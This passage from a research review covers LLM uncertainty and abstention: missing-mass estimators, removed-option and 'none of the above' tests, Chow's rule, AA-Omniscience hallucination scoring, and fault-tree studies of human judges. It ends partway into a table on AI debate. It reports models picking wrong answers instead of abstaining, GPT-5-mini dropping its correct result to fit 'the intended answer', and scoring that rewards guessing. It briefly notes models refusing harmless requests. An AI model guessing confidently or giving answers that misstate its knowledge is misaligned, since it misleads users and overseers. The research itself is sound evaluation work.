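The smallest change comes from Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*. They argue that Good-Turing is fragile when answers seen only once account for much of the observed probability, since one more or one fewer can change the estimate a lot. Their correction pulls the estimate towards 0.5, and pulls harder when it is more fragile:

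$$\operatorname{logit}(m_{\text{new}})=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\operatorname{logit}(m_{\text{old}}),\qquad \alpha=100\,e^{-F},\qquad \operatorname{logit}(m)=\ln\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

$F$ is the fragility, between 0 and 1. With these settings, the multiplier is always between 0.97 and 0.99, so an estimate of 0.2 rises only to between 0.202 and 0.206. In the researchers' example, a model answered a question about oil producers 15 times, and the correction moved the estimate from 0.2000 to 0.2037. They had set the true value at 0.21. In most of the published simulation results, the corrected estimate's score on a combined measure of error and instability differed from Good-Turing's by only 0.001 or 0.002, and sometimes Good-Turing did better.

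None of these changes helps when all the samples give the same wrong answer. McCabe and Huang prove that their estimate is zero when all the samples agree. SHADE's formulas also give an entropy of zero in that case, and the fragility correction does not change a missing mass of zero.

### Counting true answers instead

The same arithmetic can estimate the chance that the true label is new if one counts confirmed labels instead of model outputs. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) does this for classification. If $M_1$ labels appear exactly once among $n$ confirmed cases, the estimated chance that the next case has a new label is $(M_1+1)/(n+1)$. For example, if nine species appear exactly once among 999 confirmed wildlife photos, the estimate is 1%. The method uses this estimate to limit how much of the permitted error it sets aside for unseen labels.

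This works for wildlife because the same species turn up repeatedly. Open-ended questions rarely share an answer, so nearly every confirmed answer would appear only once, and the estimate would be close to 100% regardless of the model's knowledge.

For such questions, Azizi instead trains a small classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the right answer will be among the samples. It trains on questions with known answers, so it can learn which kinds of question tend to produce unanimous wrong answers. The conformal step then uses only the questions for which the classifier predicts that the samples will include the right answer. Averaged over 78 evaluations, coverage was 74% on those questions, compared with 65% on all questions.

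The classifier's mistakes limit the coverage this method can achieve. Azizi proves that if a share $\rho$ of the questions the classifier accepts have no right answer among the samples, coverage on the accepted questions lies between $1-\alpha-\rho$ and $1-\rho$. With a target of 90% and $\rho$ at 20%, coverage is between 70% and 80%. An overseer can estimate $\rho$ by checking some of the accepted questions, if someone knows the answers.

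## Multiple-choice tests with the correct option removed

When a model's candidates are its own sampled answers, someone has to check them to find out whether the right one is included. In a multiple-choice test, the tester can settle this in advance by deleting the correct option. The probability that the list contains the right answer is then zero, and any option the model picks is wrong. The tester can also ask the original question first to find out whether the model knows the answer. If it does but still picks a wrong option after the deletion, the error isn't due to ignorance.

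### Nine options, all wrong

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, ran this experiment on 1,118 mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, each with ten options. They first asked each model the original questions three times. Then they deleted the correct option and let the model choose one of the other nine or write "ABSTAIN". The instructions gave four points for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining, and told the model to abstain if none of the choices was correct. No model could earn the four points, but omitting them from the instructions would have revealed that the correct option was missing. The models reasoned in writing before answering.

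| Model | Right, with the correct option listed | Chose a wrong option after the deletion | The same, on questions solved in all three original runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
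| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

GPT-5 solved 1,080 of the questions every time, and after the deletion it picked a wrong option on about 110 of them. For the four most accurate models in the table, leaving out the questions they had not reliably solved lowers the error rate by less than two points. Accuracy on the original questions is also a poor guide. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini-3.0-Flash were almost equally accurate, but Claude Sonnet 5 chose a wrong option twice as often. (Qwen3-8B's low rate is less impressive than it looks, because it failed to finish 21% of its responses after the deletion and the rate leaves those out.)

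In two of its responses, GPT-5-mini worked out the correct answer but chose a wrong option because the correct one had been removed. One question asked for the sum of an infinite series. The model calculated 1.58198 and chose 1.581 when it was on the list. With 1.581 removed, it did the same calculation and picked 1.618 as the closest option. The other question amounts to asking how many people a party needs before it must include either three who all know each other or two who don't. After the deletion, GPT-5-mini again worked out the correct answer, three, and noted that it was not among the choices. It then switched to a better-known version of the puzzle, with three strangers instead of two, whose answer is six. Since six was on the list, it concluded that "the intended answer must be 6".

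Kim and Jung tried penalties of half a point, one point and two points for a wrong answer. Although a larger penalty lowers the expected score from guessing, none of the six models' results changed by more than 1.5 percentage points on the questions that each model had reliably solved. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), which covers penalties of up to 100, also reports that models mostly fail to abstain when they state doubts.

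The wording of the instructions mattered more. When the prompt gave only the scoring rule and said that abstaining was allowed, Gemini-3.0-Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. Telling it to abstain if it was unsure left the rate about the same, at 32.5%, while telling it to abstain if none of the choices was correct cut the rate to 9.1%. GPT-5-mini's rates for the same three prompts were 23.5%, 21.5% and 12.8%. This makes sense if the model has high confidence in its calculation, because "unsure" doesn't describe a case where the answer it calculated isn't on the list. The overseer therefore gets the best results by suspecting beforehand that the list may be incomplete. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) also reports that explicit instructions to abstain, combined with step-by-step reasoning, help, though small models benefit less.

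Results were much worse on 340 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, an older benchmark that covers subjects from law to medicine. GPT-5-mini was right 94.0% of the time when the correct option was listed. When it was removed, the model chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time, and 42.2% of the time on questions it had reliably solved. Qwen3-8B chose a wrong option 40.3% of the time, and 32.7% of the time on questions it had reliably solved. Kim and Jung tested only these two models, and the questions differ from the mathematics set in number of options as well as subject, so the comparison is rough.

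Suppose GPT-5-mini is given 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 100 of which don't list the right answer. If it stays 94% accurate on the other 900, it would get 54 of those wrong, plus about 47 of the 100. Nearly half of the errors would then come from the tenth of the questions that don't list the right answer.

However, Kim and Jung did not allow abstention on the original questions, so the results don't show how often these models would abstain when the correct option is available. A model that always wrote "ABSTAIN" would get a perfect score once the correct option was removed. The settings also limit what one can conclude about the best current models, since GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 5 at medium, and the version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025.

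### Printing "none of the above"

Other researchers have added a catch-all option, "none of the above", to the list itself, and the model can choose it like any other answer.

Good calibration on an ordinary multiple-choice question requires only weighing the listed options against each other. To test whether a model could also judge each option on its own, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". This phrase was correct only when the option it replaced had been the right answer. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy and calibration both got much worse with the phrase on the list. It chose the phrase too rarely even after seeing 20 example questions, which the researchers found particularly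 surprising.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested whether the phrase "none of the above" was itself the problem. The 28 models they tested averaged 73.8% accuracy on the original MMLU questions, 67.4% when the phrase replaced a wrong option, and 35.0% when it replaced the right one. Accuracy fell least in mathematics and most in business ethics. In an earlier education study that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average scores also fell, from 61% to 42%, when the phrase was the right answer, though on different questions.

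Tam and colleagues also recorded the probability that GPT-4o-mini gave to the letter it chose. Replacing the right answer with the phrase lowered this confidence by only about three percentage points on average, while accuracy fell from 89% to 49%. The confidence figures come from answers given without written reasoning and the accuracy figures from answers with it, so the two sets of figures describe different responses. Even so, someone monitoring only the confidence would probably have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

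Bedi, Jiang and colleagues ran a medical version of this test in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025). They replaced the right answer to 100 exam questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now correct for 68 of them. On those 68, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 81% to 43%. Accuracy fell less for two models built to reason at length, from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96% to 79% for o3-mini. With so few questions the estimates are imprecise, and DeepSeek-R1's nine-point drop could plausibly be anything from 3 to 19 points.

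*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares printing "none of these" as an option with only allowing that answer in the instructions. It tests three formats on the same reading questions, with the same correct answers deleted. The first includes "none of these" in the list of options. The second leaves it off the list, but the instructions allow the model to answer "none". The third uses the same instructions, but pools the options of five questions about the same passage into one long list. The table shows how often models chose a wrong option instead of "none" when the right answer was missing.

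| Model | Printed option | Instructions only | Instructions only, pooled list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3% | 12.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.2% | 30.0% | 69.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.0% | 57.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.2% | 77.7% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

The printed option helped all eleven models they tested, and for some it made an enormous difference. Qwen3-8B almost never answered "none" unless it could see the words on the list. (It did far better in Kim and Jung's mathematics test, where it reasoned before answering. Eltahir and colleagues turned extended reasoning off or to its lowest setting.)

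The printed option also led ten of the eleven models to reject more answerable questions than they did with the pooled list. Eltahir and colleagues could measure this because they left the right answer in some questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly rejected 27% of those, up from 14%. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) makes a related point in its title. An abstention rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the format that produced it and how often the model abstained needlessly.

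### Offering no way out

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) asked models for simple sums such as 0 + 0, offered two wrong totals, and added "Respond solely with A or B", which left the models no permitted way to decline. A model passed if it objected or gave the correct total.

GPT-4o never objected when both answers offered for a sum were wrong, although it got every sum right when one of the two was correct. Góral and colleagues then added a warning that the answer might not be in the options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had almost never objected before, now did so 99% of the time, but GPT-4o objected in only about 1% of cases. Some people also miss the problem. Of the 50 volunteers who answered three questions with no correct option, 14 spotted none of them.

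Picking a letter here isn't obviously a mistake, since the prompt requires one and a model can comply without treating the total as correct. But if a program passes only the letter on to the overseer, the overseer can't tell whether the model judged the total correct or picked it only because it had to choose.

### Why models choose anyway

Some of the apparent errors come from flawed questions. Kim and Jung began with 1,237 mathematics questions and removed 119 because the official answer was doubtful or another option could also pass as correct. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots, and its options included both 1:04, the official answer, and 15:60. GPT-5's error rate on the questions it had reliably solved was 13.5% with the flawed questions included and 10.2% without them. The filter may have missed others. In the series question, the deleted option, 1.581, was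 slightly off, since the sum rounds to 1.582, so a model had some reason to accept the nearest value. Flawed questions are a less convincing explanation for the general-knowledge results. To account for all of GPT-5-mini's errors there, about 42% of the questions it had reliably solved would need a second defensible answer, even after Kim and Jung had removed 60 of the original 400.

Another possible cause is that exam questions nearly always list the right answer, so a model trained on many of them may learn to assume that it is there. GPT-5-mini's remark about "the intended answer" expresses this closed-world assumption, although a model's written reasoning does not always reliably describe what produced its choice.

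Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, provide stronger evidence that models habitually avoid "none of the above" options. When they replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on MMLU fell from 66% to 9%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model was avoiding the phrase. They suggest that models have learned from real exams that this option is usually wrong. Training can weaken the habit. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama model on questions of this kind, and its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right. Its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong, so part of the gain came from choosing it more often whether or not it was right.

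Sánchez Salido and colleagues also blame memorisation of published tests, though their evidence for this is weaker. Models lost 57% of their accuracy on the public MMLU and 50% on a private Spanish university entrance exam, but the two tests cover different subjects. If memorised wording were the main cause, translating the questions should shrink the loss. In their results, the loss was slightly larger on the translated version of both tests.

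Neither dislike of an exam phrase nor obedience to the format fully explains why models choose a wrong option when the correct one is missing. Kim and Jung explicitly told their models to write "ABSTAIN" if no choice was correct, so an obedient model that recognised the situation would have done so. Obedience does fit the results of Góral and colleagues well, since a single added warning changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour almost completely. Among mathematics models, the version of Qwen2-Math-7B without training on human preferences objected 99% of the time, and the version with it 16%. The DeepSeekMath results complicate this explanation, because the basic version objected 92% of the time, the version trained to follow instructions 12%, and the version with further training on human preferences 100%.

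A model may instead be choosing the option that looks best compared with the others, without judging whether any is good enough. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested this on questions that a model had answered correctly in every order of the options. They showed the model each option alone and asked whether that option was correct. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o accepted 95% of the right options but rejected only 73% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B rejected just 42% of the wrong options, even though it had never chosen them in the full question. When they replaced the right option with meaningless text and allowed "no answer" as a reply, GPT-4o gave that reply about 60% of the time.

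Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options in the pooled lists with answers to unrelated questions. This raised the average accuracy of five models from 60% to 84%, above the 76% they scored on ordinary multiple choice. The models had not changed, so the improvement came from wrong options that were easier to rule out.

Choice by comparison would also help explain why mathematics is least affected. A model can calculate the answer and then look for it on the list, so its absence is easy to notice. In business ethics there is often nothing to calculate, and the model can do little else but compare the options. But comparison can't explain every case either. Góral and colleagues replaced the wrong totals with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", and GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one every time. No noun is a plausible sum, so obedience or habit explains those choices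 better.

An overseer can often avoid the problem by asking for an answer before showing the list. GPT-5-mini reached the right answer in both of its worked examples and abandoned it only to match an option. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models often searched for ways to justify the listed options, and did substantially better on puzzles about what people believe when the researchers removed the options. Qwen3-8B's accuracy without its reasoning mode fell from 55.7% to 51.0%, so models that rely on the options to find the answer may lose some accuracy this way.

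## Abstention: scoring models on when they decline to answer

In ordinary use, a model gets some questions it can answer and some it can't, so for each one it must either answer or abstain, meaning decline to answer or pass the case to someone else. The right choice depends on how likely the answer is to be correct and how much worse a wrong answer is than none.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule bears the name of C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability $P$ of being right, giving it earns on average

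$$P-(1-P)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{P-t}{1-t}.$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when $P$, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the threshold $t$, so the best policy is to answer above that threshold and abstain below it. A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 points gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 points gives 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

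The rule requires the full probability that the answer is right, not just confidence within a list. Suppose the threshold is 75%, so a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a system has 90% confidence in its best candidate. Answering appears to earn 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. But if the truth is on the list only 60% of the time, the answer is right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, and answering loses an average of 0.84 points (0.54 − 0.46 × 3 = −0.84).

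Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because the system reports the same 90% confidence within the list whether the truth is certain to be listed or is listed only 60% of the time. In the first case, 90% is more than enough to justify answering, but in the second, even 100% would be too low. So no threshold on this number can make the system answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

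### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, applies a version of this scoring to factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The models answer from memory, without tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

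Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, the main score is

$$100\times\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

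A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so Chow's threshold is 50%, ignoring partial answers. A model that abstained from every question would score 0. In November 2025 that would have ranked fourth out of 36 models, since only three gave more right answers than wrong ones. Every real model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate":

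$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Suppose a model gets 650 of 1,000 questions right, gets 175 wrong and declines 175. Its hallucination rate is 175/350, or 50%. But only 175 of the 825 answers it gave, or 21%, are wrong, and this is the figure that matters to someone who has just received an answer.

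The rate can also rise when a model improves. If this model learns the answers to 75 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 175 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 64% because the denominator falls to 275 questions.

### The results in autumn 2026

In October 2026 the company replaced the test with a harder version of 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

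Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the leading results for each measure, but not all three measures for every model. Simple formulas can fill in missing values. For example, accuracy is $(S+h)/(1+h)$, where $S$ is the main score divided by 100 and $h$ is the hallucination rate. The figures marked "about" in the table, and the limits, come from calculations like this.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
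|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | about 69% | 68% | about 22 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 59% | at least 65% | at most 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 50% | about 65% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | about 59% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | below 50% | 2 to 4 |

The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the one for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). The November article gives no accuracy figure for Astra but ranks it second, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a hallucination rate of 55%, also at max effort.

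The most accurate model in the table has the highest hallucination rate, and the least accurate has the lowest. This is partly because the rate's denominator shrinks as accuracy rises, but mostly because the models differ in how often they decline to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 abstained or gave a partial answer on only about 10% of questions, compared with about 37% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon has the best main score on the list, 54, because it gave far fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1 and only slightly fewer right ones.

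A low rate alone is not evidence that a model knows much. In September, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported on the older version of the test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong, along with many it would get right.

The questions are also much harder than most questions people ask, because the company selects them to be difficult for the best models, so a rate of 59% doesn't predict the rate in everyday use. Memorising the published questions doesn't seem to affect scores much. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

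Organisations use the term "hallucination rate" for different measurements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model at max effort. The gap between OpenAI's figures and 51% is much too large to be noise, so the two organisations must have used different questions, conditions or denominators.

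### Rewarding guesses

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading keeps models guessing. Under it, Chow's threshold is zero, so a model can't expect to gain by declining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. The first declines the other 400, and the second guesses and gets 10% of them right. The second scores 640 and the first scores 600, even though the second gives 360 wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost 1 point, the second would score 280 and the first would still score 600. If developers choose between versions of a model by their scores on tests without such a penalty, they will tend to pick the one that guesses.

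Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each test's instructions. They would also rather change how popular benchmarks are scored than add new hallucination tests, since a separate test has little effect if every other leaderboard still rewards guessing.

The argument explains why models have little incentive to abstain, but not how they would know when to. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, accept that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, and add that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards makes calibration worse. They also say that teaching a model to say "I don't know" may lead it to withhold answers it knows, while training it only on correct answers forces it to guess. Stating the penalty in the prompt may not be enough either, since changing the penalty made little difference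 in Kim and Jung's removed-option test.

Artificial Analysis has partly done what Kalai and colleagues want. Its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, gives 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains in the index partly to fewer hallucinations, so declining to answer can now move a model up a prominent leaderboard.

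However, the formula can slightly lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly and makes no new mistakes. Take a model with 680 right answers, 220 wrong answers and 100 abstentions, which are roughly Claude Fable 5.1's results. If it replaces ten of the abstentions with right answers, the accuracy part of its index score rises by 0.10 points. But its hallucination rate rises from 220/320 to 220/310, which lowers the index score by 0.11 points, for a net drop of about 0.01. The main AA-Omniscience score doesn't have this problem, because its denominator is always the total number of questions.

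The best score on the original version of the test rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026. Artificial Analysis reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort, while accuracy rose modestly. The scores don't show whether OpenAI penalised wrong answers in training or did something else.

### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a known answer, so abstaining indicates a gap in the model's own knowledge. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, collects 20 datasets that include questions no one can answer. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some omit information needed to answer them.

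Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were little better at abstaining. Training models to reason at length lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasises. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention, but the researchers did not think it solved the underlying problem.

Training with right-or-wrong rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, so the model practises only on questions that have an answer and never earns a reward for declining.

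The 2026 results suggest that reasoning need not have this effect. Gemini 4 Argon got its 4% rate with reasoning set to high, the highest setting available. More reasoning didn't always help, though, as GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on the original AA-Omniscience at high effort and 43 at the higher "xhigh" setting. But these are questions with known answers, and a model that has learned to decline questions about obscure facts may still fail to notice a false premise.

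### What abstention can detect

Abstaining below a confidence threshold works only as well as the confidence score used. The easiest score to get is the model's own stated confidence, but this can be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Mason and Anand asked models from four open families how sure they were of their answers to questions that included common facts, true but implausible facts, and plausible inventions such as a made-up syndrome or a conference talk that never took place. The models reported their highest confidence on the plausible inventions. Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, well below chance, so a system that abstained whenever it was low would have discarded correct answers and kept fabrications.

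Training can make a model's stated confidence much more accurate. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. For each training question, they sampled several answers, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and used questions with known answers to convert that spread into a probability of error. They then rewarded the model for stating a probability close to this estimate. On trivia and search questions, the average gap between stated and actual error rates fell from 42 percentage points to 7. On school mathematics, which was not in the training data, it fell from 32 to 3.

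This helps anyone applying Chow's rule, because a threshold of 75% means little when the stated confidences are off by 42 points. It doesn't help with consistent errors, because all the questions on which the samples agree get about the same target, whether the answer is right or wrong. If one unanimous answer in six is wrong, the model learns to state a 17% chance of error on every unanimous answer. That is well calibrated, but with a threshold of 75% the model answers all of these questions, including those it consistently gets wrong.

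The system needs information that the spread of its samples doesn't contain, such as labels from an answer key, to separate those mistakes from right answers. Jenane and colleagues also trained a version of the model directly on whether each answer was right. It ranked answers slightly better than the other version on familiar kinds of question, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.82, but its stated error rates on school mathematics were off by 33 points. The model may have learned from the labels how often it was wrong about trivia, and that rate didn't apply to arithmetic.

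Scoring abstention also requires an answer key. Mason and Anand prove that if a supervisor lacks the resources to check answers and can't tell a true but obscure claim from a fabricated one, both earn the same reward, so no training on those rewards can teach a model to give the true claim and withhold the fabricated one. They add that supervisors often prefer a plausible answer to "I don't know", which pushes the model towards fabrication. The proof covers supervision of a system in use, so it doesn't rule out training on examples that people have had time to check, though the model then has to generalise to questions nobody checked.

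Abstention can be a step towards an answer if the model responds to a gap in its knowledge by searching for what it doesn't know. Jackson and colleagues suggest for this reason that a model like Claude 4.5 Haiku may suit work with tools. It answered only 16% of their questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, among the lowest at the time. However, a model with a firm misconception still has no reason to search. Hu and colleagues note that an overconfident model doesn't look things up when it should, and an underconfident one wastes time and money looking up what it already knows.

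Outside checks don't depend on the model's doubt, but they cost money. Mason and Anand compared ways of choosing which answers to check when the budget covers 10%, 20% or 30% of them. Choosing by the model's token probabilities was 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points better at detecting errors than choosing by features of the text, such as length or hedging. This modest improvement requires access to probabilities that many AI companies don't provide.

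### The cost of declining

Wrong answers do more harm in some tasks than in others. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing a new software feature, where a programmer can run the code to check it. Changing the penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. This table rescores three models using their calculated numbers of right and wrong answers per 100 questions.

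| Model | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 scores highest of the three models when wrong answers carry no penalty, and lowest when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one. Carbon overtakes Opus 5.5 when the penalty exceeds about half a point. The table's scores are calculated as if the models would behave the same way under every penalty. A model that adjusted its behavior to the stated penalty could do well in all three columns.

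Someone also has to handle the questions a model declines. Suppose a company receives 1,000 questions a day as hard as these and passes every abstention or partial answer to staff, who spend five minutes on each. With Carbon, staff would get about 370 questions, which would take them 31 hours, and about 45 wrong answers would go straight to customers. With Opus 5.5, staff would get about 170 questions, which would take 14 hours, but about 170 wrong answers would go straight to customers.

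Chow's rule can take this into account. Let $k$ be the penalty for a wrong answer and $v$ the average value of passing a case on. Answering is better when

$$P>\frac{k+v}{1+k}.$$

With $k=3$ and $v=0$, the threshold is 75% as before. Suppose the staff are right 95% of the time, which is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 3, or 0.8 points a case. If we deduct 0.4 points for their time, $v$ is 0.4 and the threshold rises to 85%. If they are overloaded and we deduct 1.2 points, $v$ is −0.4 and the threshold drops to 65%. The same model should therefore decline more often when competent staff have time to help than when they are overloaded.

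The harm from declining too often is harder to see. Hu and colleagues cite research in which users were very frustrated by models that bluntly refused harmless requests because they looked dangerous. People may react similarly to a model that keeps answering "I don't know", and may stop using it or switch to one that always answers.

AA-Omniscience can't show how many of Carbon's abstentions were unnecessary, because it has no answers to grade for those questions. A tester could find out by asking them again and requiring an answer. If more than half of the forced answers were right, Carbon would be abstaining too often, given a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer. If only 5% were right, the abstentions would be well chosen, and the remaining concern would be Carbon's errors on the questions it did answer.

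## Judges asked to choose between wrong answers

When a model hands off a case or an overseer audits its answer, the judge, who may be a person or another model, often has only a short list of answers to compare. Experiments on people in the 1970s suggest that judges largely overlook possibilities the list leaves out, even when it ends with a catch-all option.

### A car that won't start

Engineers estimate the risk of failure using fault trees, diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice missing branches. They showed college students a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus "all other problems". Two groups saw versions with three of the six named branches cut.

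The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. The instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. If the students had taken account of the cuts, they would have added the missing causes' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the averages for the students and for professional mechanics who did the same task.

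| Group | Branches cut | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" should have become | "Other" became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Deleting the missing causes and rescaling the rest to sum to 100% gives 43% for the battery, 32% for fuel, 12% for the engine and 13% for "other". This is close to the first group's answers of 43%, 31%, 12% and 14%. The second group moved a little more probability to "other" than this calculation predicts.

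Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as ordinary people. But the mechanics did somewhat better than the students who saw the same diagram, moving about 41% of the missing share to "other" compared with the students' 16%. This difference is uncertain because only 13 mechanics saw the full diagram and 16 the shortened one. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

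The "should have become" figures come from other people's estimates, not from repair records. Seeing "mischief" on the full diagram may have made students overestimate it. If so, the correct adjustment would be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller to explain the whole gap.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether the effect arises because participants may have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes. They varied how credible the cover story was and attributed none of the effect to credibility. They also tested whether people fail to think of the missing causes, and whether they are unsure what each branch covers.

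Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offer a different explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They suggest that people start by dividing the probability equally among the listed categories and then adjust too little. With four categories, each starts at 25%, including the catch-all, no matter how many causes it covers. This would also explain another result from the 1978 study, in which a cause seemed more important when the diagram showed it as two branches. Bayesian model averaging has the same weakness when a list contains duplicate models. Fox and Clemen found that knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

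Adding an "other" option to an auditor's form is therefore unlikely to be enough. Asking the auditor to name some missing possibilities before seeing the list might help more, although these experiments did not test that.

### Debate with a fixed pair of answers

Many proposals for overseeing advanced AI rely on judges who know less than the systems they judge. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks one. Its proponents hope that each debater will expose the flaws in the other's case, and that a true answer will be easier to defend than a false one.

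*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. In each three-round debate, one debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, while the judge saw only their arguments and a mark showing which quotes were genuine.

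| Method | Language model as judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
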